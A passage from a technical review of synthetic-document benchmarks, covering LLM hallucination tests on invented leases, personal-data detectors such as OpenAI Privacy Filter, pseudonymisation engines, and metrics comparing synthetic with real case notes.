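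*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes a method, RIKER, that avoids this problem. It first fills a database with invented people, companies, properties and leases, and the connections between them. A program then writes leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from the database without using an LLM. Its templates vary the style, the order of sections and the standard clauses. The sales agent who closed a lease has the same name in the field report about it, so questions can span several documents. The correct answer to a question such as "How many leases does this landlord have?" comes from counting records in the database.

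Some questions ask for a fact from one document, some require combining several documents, and some ask about things the documents don't contain. The trap questions in the last group use names that the program could have chosen but didn't, or ask about an optional detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used the method to test 35 models whose weights are public, processing 172 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in all. Each model received the documents as part of its prompt and answered the questions eight times at each of four settings for randomness. The table shows how often the models invented an answer to a trap question, using each model's best setting:

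| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest rate of invention | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% | 0 |

At the shortest length, the median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions. Part of the rise at 200,000 tokens occurs because GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, can't accept that much text and is missing from those results. But some models also got much worse. GLM 4.6 invented answers 7% of the time at the shortest length and nearly 70% at the longest. Most of these models have since been overtaken, so the rates describe late 2025.

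The more lasting result is that finding facts and admitting that they are missing are separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, but on the trap questions Llama invented an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM only 3.4%. Without the trap questions, they would have scored about the same. Both models read the same documents, so it is hard to blame the templates for such a large difference.

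These percentages are also easy to misread. Roig concludes at one point that the best model "fabricates 1.19% of answers", but that figure is a share of the trap questions. If 2% of employees' questions concern something that isn't in the files, a model that invents answers to a quarter of those will invent answers to 0.5% of all questions. A company can't learn from the database how often its employees will ask such questions.

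Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings and tested four models on each to check that the scores didn't depend on particular names and dates. The two best models' scores varied by 1.5 percentage points across the sets, and the weakest model's by 6.1. This is good evidence that a fresh set can replace one that has leaked into training data. It is little evidence of how the models would perform on real leases, because all four sets came from the same generator.

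Exact answer keys can still be wrong when the answer requires judgement. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work, four of which used invented documents. A seeded script generated these documents and their key together. One task was to classify a client under European investment rules. In one case, the client's figures fell just short of every threshold, but the key counted them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. None of the automatic checks caught the error, and Ahuja found it only after noticing that the results looked implausible.

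### Is a score on clean documents an upper bound?

The invented documents in Ahuja's study imitate real fund documents in their structure and legal phrasing, but they have no scanning defects, broken tables or inconsistent drafting. He argues that the models would therefore score lower on real filings. *Mind the Gap* similarly calls its drops in performance "likely a lower bound", because real deployments add specialist vocabulary to the messy writing.

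Roig accepts that a good score on RIKER doesn't guarantee good results in use, but says that a system that can't extract facts from the synthetic documents will fail on real ones. This is true only if the synthetic documents are no harder than real ones. Several hundred field reports made from the same templates might be unusually easy to mix up, although some real companies' reports are just as repetitive.

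All three arguments consider mainly the ways in which invented documents are easier. A fuller account of the test result would be:

> error rate in the test = error rate in use − errors avoided because the documents are cleaner + errors added because they are unnatural or deliberately hard

Suppose a detector misses 10% of the towns in real letters. If the test's clean pages prevent misses on 4% of the towns and its strange names cause misses on another 2%, the miss rate in the test will be 8%, and the test score will be an upper bound on performance in use, as Ahuja expects. If the strange names cause misses on 7%, the miss rate in the test will be 13%, and the detector will do better in use than in the test. Knowing that the pages are clean doesn't tell the developer which case applies.

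Ahuja's own tasks contain difficulties that could lower the scores. In one, the model has to decide whether an account's closing balance agrees with a list of 15 to 24 transactions and, if not, by how much it is off. Half of the test cases contain a deliberate discrepancy. A model that correctly approves 98% of accurate balances and notices 70% of discrepancies would be right in 84% of these cases. If only 2% of real statements contain a discrepancy, the same model would be right about 97% of the time in use, even if the real pages are no cleaner. The developer could correct for this by reweighting the results to match the real discrepancy rate, but the uncorrected score is not an upper bound on accuracy in use.

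The study also includes real filings, but they can't settle the matter because the models do different work with them:

| Task | Documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fixed fields | Invented | 100% |
| Screening names against a list | Invented | 98.3% |
| Reconciling balances | Invented | 79.9% |
| Classifying clients | Invented | 88.9% |
| Summarising with sources | Real | 96.4% |
| Comparing fund terms | Real | 88.1% |

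The models did better at summarising real filings than at reconciling invented balances, but this shows only that the tasks differ. The summaries also had to meet a much easier standard. A script checked whether each quoted passage appears in the filing, whereas the reconciliations had to get a number exactly right.

Swapping names in real sentences allows a more direct comparison. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, tested detectors of names on three collections of English text. They made one version by shuffling the real names among the sentences and another by using Faker for people and places. The figures are F1 scores for one family of detectors, with a separate model trained for each collection:

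| Source of the sentences | Original names | Shuffled real names | Faker names |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia, questions and searches | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Social media | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Faker's names made the news test harder and the social media test easier. The shuffled version helps to separate the effect of strange names from that of real names in the wrong place, though not perfectly, because shuffling also changed organisations and other types that Faker left alone. In one shuffled sentence, a spokesman speaks to Watford instead of Reuters. Still, since the same library can make one test harder and another easier, an evaluator can't assume which effect it will have on a new set of documents.

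Running the same task on real documents and scoring it the same way would show whether models do better or worse on them. Ahuja based his invented documents on six real fund documents, but didn't score models on the real ones. To score the extraction of the same twelve fields from these, a person would have to record at most 72 answers. But every model already scored 100% on this task with the invented documents, so real ones could only match or lower that score. For harder tasks, such as reconciling balances, scores could go either way, but testing this would require real account statements, which are private.

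## Why can a system pass on one generator's documents and fail on others?

Every generator repeats certain patterns in its documents. Roig's four sets of leases gave similar scores because one program wrote them all, and another program might have written leases that were much harder for the same models. A developer who keeps fixing a system until it passes on one generator's documents may be fitting it to that generator's patterns. But a low score on someone else's documents can also have a more ordinary cause, such as a different rule about what counts as personal data.

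### An engine tuned on six earlier test sets

A lawyer who wants help from an outside LLM can protect clients by pseudonymising each document first. A program on the lawyer's own computer replaces every name, address and account number with a placeholder such as PERSON_1, sends the text out, and puts the real values back into the answer. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested five existing open-source tools for this job, along with a new engine built by the same author. The test used 1,000 generated documents per language, a mix of contracts, certificates, business letters, staff records and hospital discharge summaries. The table shows how many of them still had at least one whole value visible:

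| Tool | Russian | UK English |
|---|---|---|
| The author's engine | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| pii-guard | 60.8% | Russian only |
| GLiNER Guard | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Presidio | 87.1% | 61.1% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 97.0% | 81.1% |
| Prompt Anonymizer | English only | 100% |

The existing tools are not as bad as these figures suggest. A UK document contains about 26 values that count as a leak if missed, so a tool that missed each one independently 3% of the time would leak in 55% of documents. To meet the test's threshold of leaking in no more than 2% of documents, it could miss only about one value in 1,300. The generator also adds noise, such as typing errors and unusual number formats, to about 40% of the documents. GLiNER Guard leaks in 86.0% of the noisy UK documents and 38.3% of the others. If only a tenth of a law firm's real documents were that noisy, GLiNER Guard would leak in 43% of them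 overall at the same rates.

The engine adds a layer of rules to pii-guard and GLiNER Guard. Once it has found a name, for instance, it masks every other mention of that name in the document, which should help with real documents too. But six earlier test sets from the same generator guided its development. After each one, Beskorovainyi studied the errors and changed the engine. These are the results for UK documents, starting with the third set:

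| Test set | Whole value visible | Any part of a value visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | not reported |
| 4 | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 13.8% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The big drop in the last column followed a review of the fifth set, which found that the engine often masked a postcode but left the town visible. The later sets were no easier, since the existing tools' leak rates stayed within 3.7 percentage points from the fourth set to the seventh. So the engine did improve on this generator's documents, but these results don't show how much of the improvement carries over to other generators' documents.

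Results on Nemotron-PII, a synthetic collection made by NVIDIA, partly answer this question. On the seventh set, the engine found 99.98% of UK names, addresses and organisations, and GLiNER Guard found 88.9%. On Nemotron-PII, the engine found 98.3% and GLiNER Guard 98.7%, so the engine's 11-point lead disappeared. The engine still leaked in fewer of the Nemotron texts (0.9% against 4.0%), but Beskorovainyi's generator had inserted 83% of the identity and account numbers in them. Of the 553 numbers originally in the texts, the engine found 552 and GLiNER Guard 548.

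The evidence for a large lead therefore comes only from documents made by the engine's own author. The lead may still be real, because GLiNER Guard was trained partly on Nemotron-PII, which left the engine little room to beat it there, and the shorter texts probably repeat fewer names.

### What publishing the test in advance can prevent

Before running any tool on the seventh set, Beskorovainyi published its files, the rules for judging the results, the plan for the run and a promise to publish the outcome whatever it was. The repository also included a hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The author then couldn't quietly drop documents the engine failed on or relax a threshold. The promise also ended a cycle in which each disappointing result could lead to another test set.

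On the seventh set, the engine correctly restored 94.6% of the Russian name placeholders, well short of the required 99%. Most of the errors were wrong surname forms, such as the plural Kharitony for Kharitonov.

Rules published in advance can still be wrong. On the sixth set, the published scoring program found no failed restorations in 1,520 answers. A later check showed that the engine had stored 151 of 1,097 Russian names in the wrong form. The program couldn't detect these errors because it compared each answer with the stored name. With a stricter program, the restoration rate for names on the same set fell to 93.8–95.0%.

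The hash published in advance proves that nobody altered the seventh set, but the program that made the set had already shaped the engine six times. Beskorovainyi chose the difficult formats, such as identity numbers written in words or with dots, and built the engine to handle them. The generator and the engine even share the code for checksums, so Beskorovainyi calls the identifier results "close to circular". If real contracts contain a difficulty that Beskorovainyi never thought of, the generator probably doesn't produce it and the engine probably doesn't handle it. Beskorovainyi tested no real documents and doesn't claim that the results would hold on them.

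### Home datasets

Beskorovainyi applied a "no home dataset" rule to the existing tools, so a dataset released by a tool's makers doesn't count towards the verdict on that tool. GLiNER Guard found 87.1% of Russian identifiers on its makers' dataset but only 70.8% on the one from the makers of pii-guard. Some of that gap may arise because the pii-guard dataset is harder. Of its 223 SNILS numbers (a Russian insurance identifier), 218 have an invalid checksum or are written in words. But GLiNER Guard also found only 72.9% on Beskorovainyi's seventh set, which neither team made, so its score on its makers' dataset looks unusually high.

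The rule has gaps. It doesn't count Nemotron-PII as a home dataset for GLiNER Guard, because NVIDIA made it, but training on a dataset can help a detector as much as sharing its makers. The rule is harder to apply to the engine, which contains both pii-guard and GLiNER Guard. Each Russian dataset is a home dataset for one of its parts, and Beskorovainyi gives the engine no verdict on either. Its verdict is based on the seventh dataset instead, which is also a home dataset.

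Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, found a similar effect among programs that remove identifiers from hospital notes. One program, deid, was developed on a collection of nursing notes and has a list of local hospitals, which adds about 11 percentage points to its recall on those notes. Burkin's own system beat deid by 3.2 points on discharge summaries that Burkin had filled with invented details. Deid looks places up in lists of real ones, so the lead shrank to about 1.5 points without the invented hospitals and cities.

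### One detector, many scores

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector of personal data, in April 2026. It labels each token as one of eight types, such as a private person's name or an account number, or as none of them. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports an F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic collection in six languages published by AI4Privacy. It reports an F1 of 0.545 on SPY, the legal and medical questions generated by Savkin and colleagues' pipeline.

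Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the detector on 32 benchmarks and compared it on six of them with GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM from 2024. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting* adds a score on the 100 templated tax forms, payslips and similar papers mentioned earlier. All the test sets in this table are synthetic:

| Test set | Scored by | Precision | Recall | F1 | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
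| PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | |
| PII-Masking-300k | Uppala | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.543 |
| Kiji (customer support) | Uppala | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 | 0.420 |
| Templated forms | *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting* | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.587 | |
| Nemotron-PII | Uppala | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.478 |
| Gretel (finance) | Uppala | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| SPY, both parts | OpenAI | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 | |
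| SPY, medical | Uppala | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.702 |
| SPY, legal | Uppala | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 | 0.587 |

A company choosing between the two models would pick Privacy Filter after testing on PII-Masking-300k and GPT-4o after testing on SPY. OpenAI didn't train the filter on the training portion of PII-Masking-300k, so it hadn't simply memorised that collection. But the collection is regular enough for a model to learn quickly. An older model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.888, higher than the filter, after Uppala trained it on just 500 of the collection's texts.

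### Different metrics

Some of the spread comes from different scoring rules. OpenAI's figures in the table are calculated per token, while Uppala requires a detection to start and end at exactly the right characters. Suppose a text contains one address, "14 Mill Lane Otley", and the detector marks only "Mill Lane Otley". If each word is one token, precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. Under exact matching, this counts as one false alarm and one miss, so F1 is 0. F1 is 1 under a rule that accepts any overlap, as in *Mind the Gap*.

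OpenAI also scored the same output on CredData, a collection of passwords and keys in program code, by token and by exact span, and got 0.842 and 0.617. On PII-Masking-300k the two scores were much closer, at 0.960 and 0.926. The metric therefore explains only about a third of the gap between OpenAI's 0.960 and Uppala's 0.855. The rest probably comes from the choice of texts and how the labels were prepared, since OpenAI removed types that the filter doesn't cover and corrected some obvious errors by rule before scoring.

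Exact matching may also have lowered GPT-4o's score more than the filter's. GPT-4o returns a list of strings, and Uppala's program searches for them in the text. Uppala suggests that GPT-4o often got the boundaries wrong on highly structured data, but didn't test this. Scoring the same answers by overlap would show how much of the filter's lead on PII-Masking-300k depends on requiring exact boundaries.

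### Different rules about what counts

SPY's answer key covers only the person asking the question, although a hospital might well want a doctor's name masked too. This is the rule that lowered Presidio's precision so much. OpenAI attributes its filter's low precision on SPY to the same rule, and some of the missed items to unusual kinds of account number.

The results of further training support this explanation. With 1% of SPY's training texts, the filter's F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.879, and with 10% it reached 0.962. Precision rose most, from 0.414 to 0.963, as one would expect if the filter was already finding names and only had to learn whose names to ignore. But the training and test texts came from the same pipeline, so the filter may also have learned patterns in Llama-3-70B's writing. The F1 of 0.962 shows that the filter can learn SPY, but not that it can handle real patients' questions.

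The rule doesn't fully explain the filter's low precision, because GPT-4o was scored against the same answer key. GPT-4o's recall of 0.949 on the medical questions and its F1 together imply a precision of about 0.56, compared with 0.324 for the filter. Uppala prompted GPT-4o to find all personal data, so it had no instruction to ignore other people either.

Beskorovainyi's test shows more clearly how much such rules can matter. Privacy Filter has no category for organisations, so every unmasked company name counted as a leak. Ignoring organisations cuts its leak rate on UK documents from 81.1% to 33.0%. On Russian documents the rate falls only from 97.0% to 87.1%, so most of the Russian failures have another cause.

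These disagreements are common. Jha (2026) combined ten public datasets in *PIIBench* and found that their labelling schemes were incompatible. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) relabels several collections under one set of criteria before training on them.

A better rulebook can't settle some disagreements, because people differ about privacy. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) marks some details in its documents as sensitive in any setting and others as dependent on context. The study's 85 participants masked 89.4% of the always-sensitive details and 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Some people masked nearly all the context-dependent details and others hardly any. If an answer key is based on one of these views, choices that reflect the other will count as errors, whether a person or a detector made them.

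### Labels missing from the answer key

OpenAI's staff reviewed the filter's apparent errors on PII-Masking-300k and found that many were errors in the dataset. They had an LLM, GPT-5.4, examine each detection that had no matching label. It classified about 10,000 of these as personal data that the dataset's makers had failed to label, in 8,000 texts, or about one in six. Human reviewers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with all of them. By the rule of three, up to about 3% could still be wrong, which would hardly change the result.

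Not counting these detections as false alarms raised precision from 0.940 to 0.968 and F1 from 0.960 to 0.974. So there were many missing labels, but they explain little of the gap between this collection and SPY.

The correction also covered only what the filter had found, so names that both the dataset and the filter missed stayed unlabelled. OpenAI did check labelled items that the filter had not detected, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the human reviewers only 85% of the time, and OpenAI made no changes. The corrected score is therefore specific to this filter. Another detector would find different unlabelled names and would need its own review before anyone could compare the two fairly.

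Answer keys for real documents can also be incomplete. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that the human-made answer key for children's cancer notes left out some identifiers.

### Weaknesses that better scoring would not remove

OpenAI also tested how much the filter depends on cue words. In one set of short English sentences the cue comes first, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". In another it comes afterwards, as in "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", and in a third the number stands alone. Each set has about 1,200 examples. The figures are recall:

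| Type | Cue first | Cue afterwards | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| All eight types | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

The last column is hard to interpret, because a person couldn't be sure that "442 222 47571" is a phone number either. The first two columns are more informative because their sentences contain the same information. The filter can use the text on either side of a number, yet it misses more than 40% of phone numbers when the cue comes after the number, which no labelling rule would justify. A generator whose templates all resemble forms, with "Phone:" before each number, would never reveal this failure.

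The filter also misses many values written in unusual formats. Its recall was 0.674 on 156 texts with digits written as words and 0.631 on 270 texts with odd spacing inside the values. OpenAI made these tests, like the cue tests, by prompting GPT models, so the results don't measure how often the filter fails in real use.

Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, found a similar dependence on cues in other detectors. They listed variations of 16 types of personal data from India, the UK, the US and elsewhere, such as driving licence numbers in different formats, and had GPT-4o-mini write a short text around each example. They discarded the roughly 30% of texts in which the model had lost or altered the value, which left about 17,000. They then ran Presidio and two popular downloadable models, Piiranha and StarPII, on each remaining text. The detectors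 found no personal data in 28% of these 51,000 runs.

Half of the test categories name the type of data, as in "Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011", and half don't. On the plainest texts, omitting the type raised the share of empty outputs from 22% to 39% for Piiranha, from 3% to 12% for Presidio and from 54% to 91% for StarPII. StarPII was built to find personal data in program code, so its poor results mainly show that it is unsuited to letters.

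Counting empty outputs understates how often a detector misses the value under test, because most of the texts contain other personal data, and finding any of it is enough to avoid an empty output. This may be why the deliberately noisy texts, which ought to be harder, gave Piiranha an empty output only 7% of the time. Singh and Narayanan's other main figure, that the detectors gave the wrong type to 67% of the values, overstates failure, because a bank account number labelled as a passport number still gets masked. They don't report the share of values left visible, which matters most for privacy and lies somewhere between the two measures.

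### Privacy Filter on real text

OpenAI's launch announcement describes the filter as designed for "noisy, real-world text", but both of the collections used for its headline scores on personal data are synthetic. Burkin's comparison of hospital programs provides an independent test on real writing:

| Clinical text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real nursing notes with replaced identifiers | 32.9% | 59.2% |
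| Real discharge summaries with generated identifiers | 28.8% | 96.4% |
| Search queries written by GPT-4o | 70.2% | 96.7% |

Burkin counts any overlap as a match and ignores the type, so strict matching can't explain the low recall. Different label rules explain some of it, because the answer key follows HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and includes dates and hospital names that the filter may leave alone by design.

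Label rules are unlikely to explain all of it. In the discharge summaries, 12,632 of the 29,023 items are names that Burkin inserted into gaps that gave no clear sign of what they had held. The filter found only 8,359 items in total, so it must have missed at least a third of these names. But the names may be unusually hard to find, since a specialised hospital model, the Stanford/Penn de-identifier, found only 41% of them. The nursing notes are better evidence because the collection's creators replaced the original identifiers with realistic ones, and the same hospital model found 96.1% of those.

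Privacy Filter did even worse in a test by Tonic.ai, which sells a competing product called Textual. *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) used more than 500 documents like those Tonic.ai's customers send, including health records, contracts, call transcripts and web pages. Privacy Filter's F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.65 across the four groups, and Textual's from 0.92 to 0.99. Privacy Filter found 38% of the personal data in the health records and 10% in the web pages.

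Tonic.ai trains Textual on the same kinds of data as these documents, so Textual's scores on them are weak evidence. The filter's low recall is more informative, but it is also in doubt because of how the documents were labelled. One miss that Steele cites is a tea shop's email address for customer orders. OpenAI's definition covers email addresses that people use for personal communication, so the filter was right to leave it. Steele also used the default setting, which favours precision. Another setting recovered 14 of the 15 items in a few examples, but it produced five times as many detections and marked words such as "please" as names.

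Steele then trained the filter on Tonic.ai's documents. With 500 of them, its F1 reached 0.92 on health records but only 0.45 on web pages, and even with 10,000 it reached only 0.82 on web pages. If the filter had only needed to learn Tonic.ai's labelling rules, it should have improved as quickly on web pages as on health records. Its slower improvement suggests that the web contains many forms of personal data that the filter doesn't recognise.

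Brynjólfsson and colleagues, who had no detector of their own to promote, labelled 200 documents by hand, about half of them based on real source documents with synthetic details added. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 on their measure, level with the best of the other small detectors, while large LLMs using editing tools averaged 0.71. The measure gives partial credit for incomplete masking and doesn't require a detector to mask context-dependent details, so the 0.58 isn't comparable with an F1 score. The results suggest that the filter is competitive among small detectors but still misses a lot.

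A detector trained on synthetic text can still work on real text. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on synthetic data that had the highest F1 in the paper's own tests on two collections of naturally occurring legal and medical text. Few synthetic benchmarks have been compared with real documents even to that extent. *REDACT* (2026), which covers 25 languages, acknowledges that it hasn't yet measured how well its results agree with results on real data.

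## How close do documents written by language models come to real ones?

A large language model can write a fluent contract or hospital note from one sentence of instructions. The result doesn't repeat the fixed wording of a template, but it may differ from real documents in length, subject matter or the kinds of mistakes it contains. An evaluator who has some real documents can measure these differences before testing any system. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) distinguishes this kind of direct measurement from judging the data by how well a system performs after using it. The distinction matters because documents that are good for training a system can still make a misleading test.

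### From a one-line prompt to a list of facts

The simplest method is to ask a language model for a document described in one line. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, used this method as a baseline for generating case notes, the records that social workers write after each contact with a client. They gave GPT-5.2 a type of visit, a problem and a service, plus general instructions on style, and it wrote 162 notes, making up all the other details.

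A longer prompt gives more control. Lopes and Félix (2026), in *LusoClin*, wanted clinical notes in European Portuguese, few of which are public. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on anonymised real notes. They then prompted it to write one paragraph of 10 sentences and 130 words, without section headings or repeated sentences, and included in the prompt up to four real notes that mentioned a randomly chosen disease. The requested length matched the average real note, but the real notes varied more in their number of sentences. Of the 100,000 notes the model wrote, Lopes and Félix kept 54,518. They dropped most of the others because a classifier judged them to be in Brazilian Portuguese, the language of most of the real notes they used.

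In *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, Brundage (2026) had a model write the templates. A program first masked the identifying details in real veterinary notes. The model then wrote new notes with placeholders for names, clinics and dates, which the program filled in on a local computer. This kept real names away from the model and made the labels exact.

Lin and colleagues' main method settles the facts before asking for any prose. They had 62,901 usable notes on 1,681 clients of a US agency that helps people with housing, and worked in five steps:

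1. A program removes names and other identifying details from the real notes. A model running locally then turns each note into a form with 40 fields, such as housing status, services provided and next steps.
2. Another program counts how often each value occurs, which values occur together and how they change from one note to the next.
3. From these counts it draws a whole history for an invented client, then blanks some fields, because real notes leave things out.
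4. GPT-5.2 writes a note from each form. It also receives context from the client's earlier notes, some style settings and a few redacted real notes as examples.
5. The researchers check that the new notes don't copy passages from the real ones.

This produced 3,137 notes about 87 invented clients. Each note comes with a form that could serve as its gold label, but the model doesn't always follow the form. In one published example, the form lists the visit as an intake, while the note describes a follow-up to the client's last visit. Lin and colleagues had another LLM compare every completed field with its note, and it reported contradictions in 3.8% of cases. Most concerned the type of visit, where the rate was about 16%. It also reported that about 8% of the concrete facts, such as housing status, were missing from the notes or contradicted. If the forms were used to grade a system on extracting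 these facts, it would lose points for not finding facts that the notes omit. Nobody compared the LLM's judgments with a person's, so these rates are rough.

The method produces documents close to real ones by drawing on tens of thousands of real examples. Roig notes that synthetic data is generally circular in this way, because modelling a field requires the data that the developer hoped to do without. An agency with private notes can use the method to produce documents it can share, but a developer with no real notes cannot use it.

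### Four measures of distance

A direct way to compare two sets of documents is to train a classifier to tell them apart, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) describe in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The evaluator labels equal numbers of real and synthetic documents by origin, shuffles them and sets some aside. The classifier learns from the rest and then guesses the origin of those set aside. If the two sets come from the same distribution, it will be right about half the time. With 400 documents set aside, chance alone would raise its accuracy above 54% only about one time in twenty.

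Many studies report the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random synthetic document as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUC shows that some difference exists but not that it matters. If every synthetic letter used curly quotation marks and every real one used straight ones, the AUC would be 1, even though a name detector might do equally well on both.

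A result near chance also does not prove that synthetic documents are similar to real ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test set of faulty citations, compared synthetic and real examples on title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of nine types of error, but warns that such tests cannot distinguish "similar" from "insufficient data".

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no classifier. A program called an encoder first converts each document into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. A formula then scores the similarity of any two lists. In the form that *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives, put into words, the squared discrepancy is:

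> MMD² = average similarity of two real documents + average similarity of two synthetic documents − 2 × average similarity of a real and a synthetic document

If two real letters have an average similarity of 0.5, two synthetic ones 0.7, and a mixed pair 0.5, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.2. It is above 0 because the synthetic letters are too similar to each other. If they were as varied as the real ones, all three averages would be 0.5 and MMD² would be 0.

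The units of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are hard to interpret, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out. *DocScope* (2026) reports a low MMD between its generated questions about long documents and expert-written questions from another benchmark. To judge how low it is, a reader would need to know the MMD between two sets of expert-written questions.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares proportions, such as the share of sentences that make a referral or report what a client said. For each category, let p be its share in the real set, q its share in the synthetic set, and m the average of the two. Then:

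> JSD = ½ × sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 if all the proportions match and 1 if the sets have no category in common. If 30% of real sentences but only 10% of synthetic ones report a client's words, and all other sentences count as one category, the divergence is about 0.05. So even when the divergence is small, there can be differences that a tester would care about.

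Each of these three measures gives a single number, so a poor score could mean that the synthetic documents are unrealistic or that they are realistic but not varied enough. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) therefore proposed two numbers, one for realism and one for variety. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that Lin and colleagues use, which was originally developed for images.

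Each real document can be pictured as a point on a map, with a circle around it that reaches its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Support precision is the share of synthetic documents that fall inside at least one of these circles. Support recall is the share of real documents that fall inside circles drawn the same way around the synthetic ones. A generator that wrote only perfect appointment reminders would have high support precision and almost no support recall.

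Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that generated pictures of lemons and broccoli scored well on the usual single-number measure, even though the generator had missed much of the variety in the real photographs.

### Plausible notes, missing variety

Lin and colleagues applied all of these measures to their case notes. They used a program to sort every sentence into one of 12 types for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and they used embeddings for the other measures.

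| Measure | Fact-first notes against real ones | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Support precision | 0.690 | 0.806 between two real samples |
| Support recall | 0.144 | 0.800 between two real samples |
| Classifier's AUC | 0.966 | 0.5 by chance |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.018 | 0.074 for one-line prompts |
| MMD² | 0.024 | 0.172 for one-line prompts |

The first two rows need to be read against the comparison between real samples, because even real notes don't all fall near other real notes. By that standard, 0.690 is not far below the best possible result. But only 14% of real notes lie near synthetic ones, whereas 80% lie near notes in another real sample. Most of the synthetic notes are therefore plausible, but they lack most of the variety of real notes. A second encoder gave higher figures but the same pattern, with a support recall of 0.223 for the synthetic notes and 0.843 for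 the second real sample.

The amount of missing variety is less certain. Support recall gives low scores to synthetic notes that bunch together, because their circles are small and a real note can lie just outside them. A related measure, coverage, usually draws the circles around the real documents instead. It was 0.566 for the synthetic notes, compared with 0.971 between real samples.

The small number of invented clients may also lower the figure. There are only 87, and one of them has 363 notes, while the real samples can draw on 1,681 people. Lin and colleagues tested this effect on whole client histories. The histories of the 54 invented clients with more than one note came close to 4.3% of the real histories, while those of random groups of 54 real clients came close to only 18.6%. The small number of clients therefore explains much of the shortfall, but the invented histories still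 matched less than a quarter as many real histories as the same number of real clients did.

A classifier can reach an AUC of 0.966 even when support precision is close to that of real notes, because it can combine many slight differences, none of which would move a note out of the area where real ones lie. Word count alone gave an AUC of only 0.554, so length isn't one of these differences. Sixteen features of surface style, such as punctuation and capitalization, gave 0.822. How much these features matter depends on the system under test. They could affect a name detector that relies on capitals but might make no difference to a detector that looks for account numbers.

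On the last two measures in the table, the fact-first notes are 4.1 and 7.1 times closer to real notes than the one-line notes are. But both measures behave like squared distances, and taking square roots reduces the advantage to about 2.0 and 2.7 times. Sample size doesn't explain the advantage, because random sets of 162 fact-first notes gave nearly the same values as the full set. However, the fact-first model also received real notes as examples and the one-line model received none, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the facts, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Adding the same examples to the one-line prompt would help to settle this.

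### What the case notes leave out

Developers can see what to fix from counts of particular features, but not from the distances. Compared with real notes, the synthetic ones contain too many explicit referrals to services (by 3.7 percentage points) and too few client responses (by 6.1 points). Real caseworkers often write several sentences in a row about what a client said, while the synthetic notes tend to switch to a different kind of content with each sentence.

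| Feature | Real notes | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence followed by another of the same type | 20.9% | 13.6% |
| Contact with another person or agency | 42.0% | 6.9% |
| Next steps | 42.2% | 16.4% |
| Amount of help given | 23.5% | 6.1% |
| Copied email threads | about 9% | 0% |

The figures for contacts, next steps and amounts come from the forms, and GPT-5.2 may have added such details while writing. But the sentence counts also show too few contacts with other people, so the shortage isn't confined to the forms. Because it begins when the program draws the facts, before GPT-5.2 writes anything, a better writing model would not remove it.

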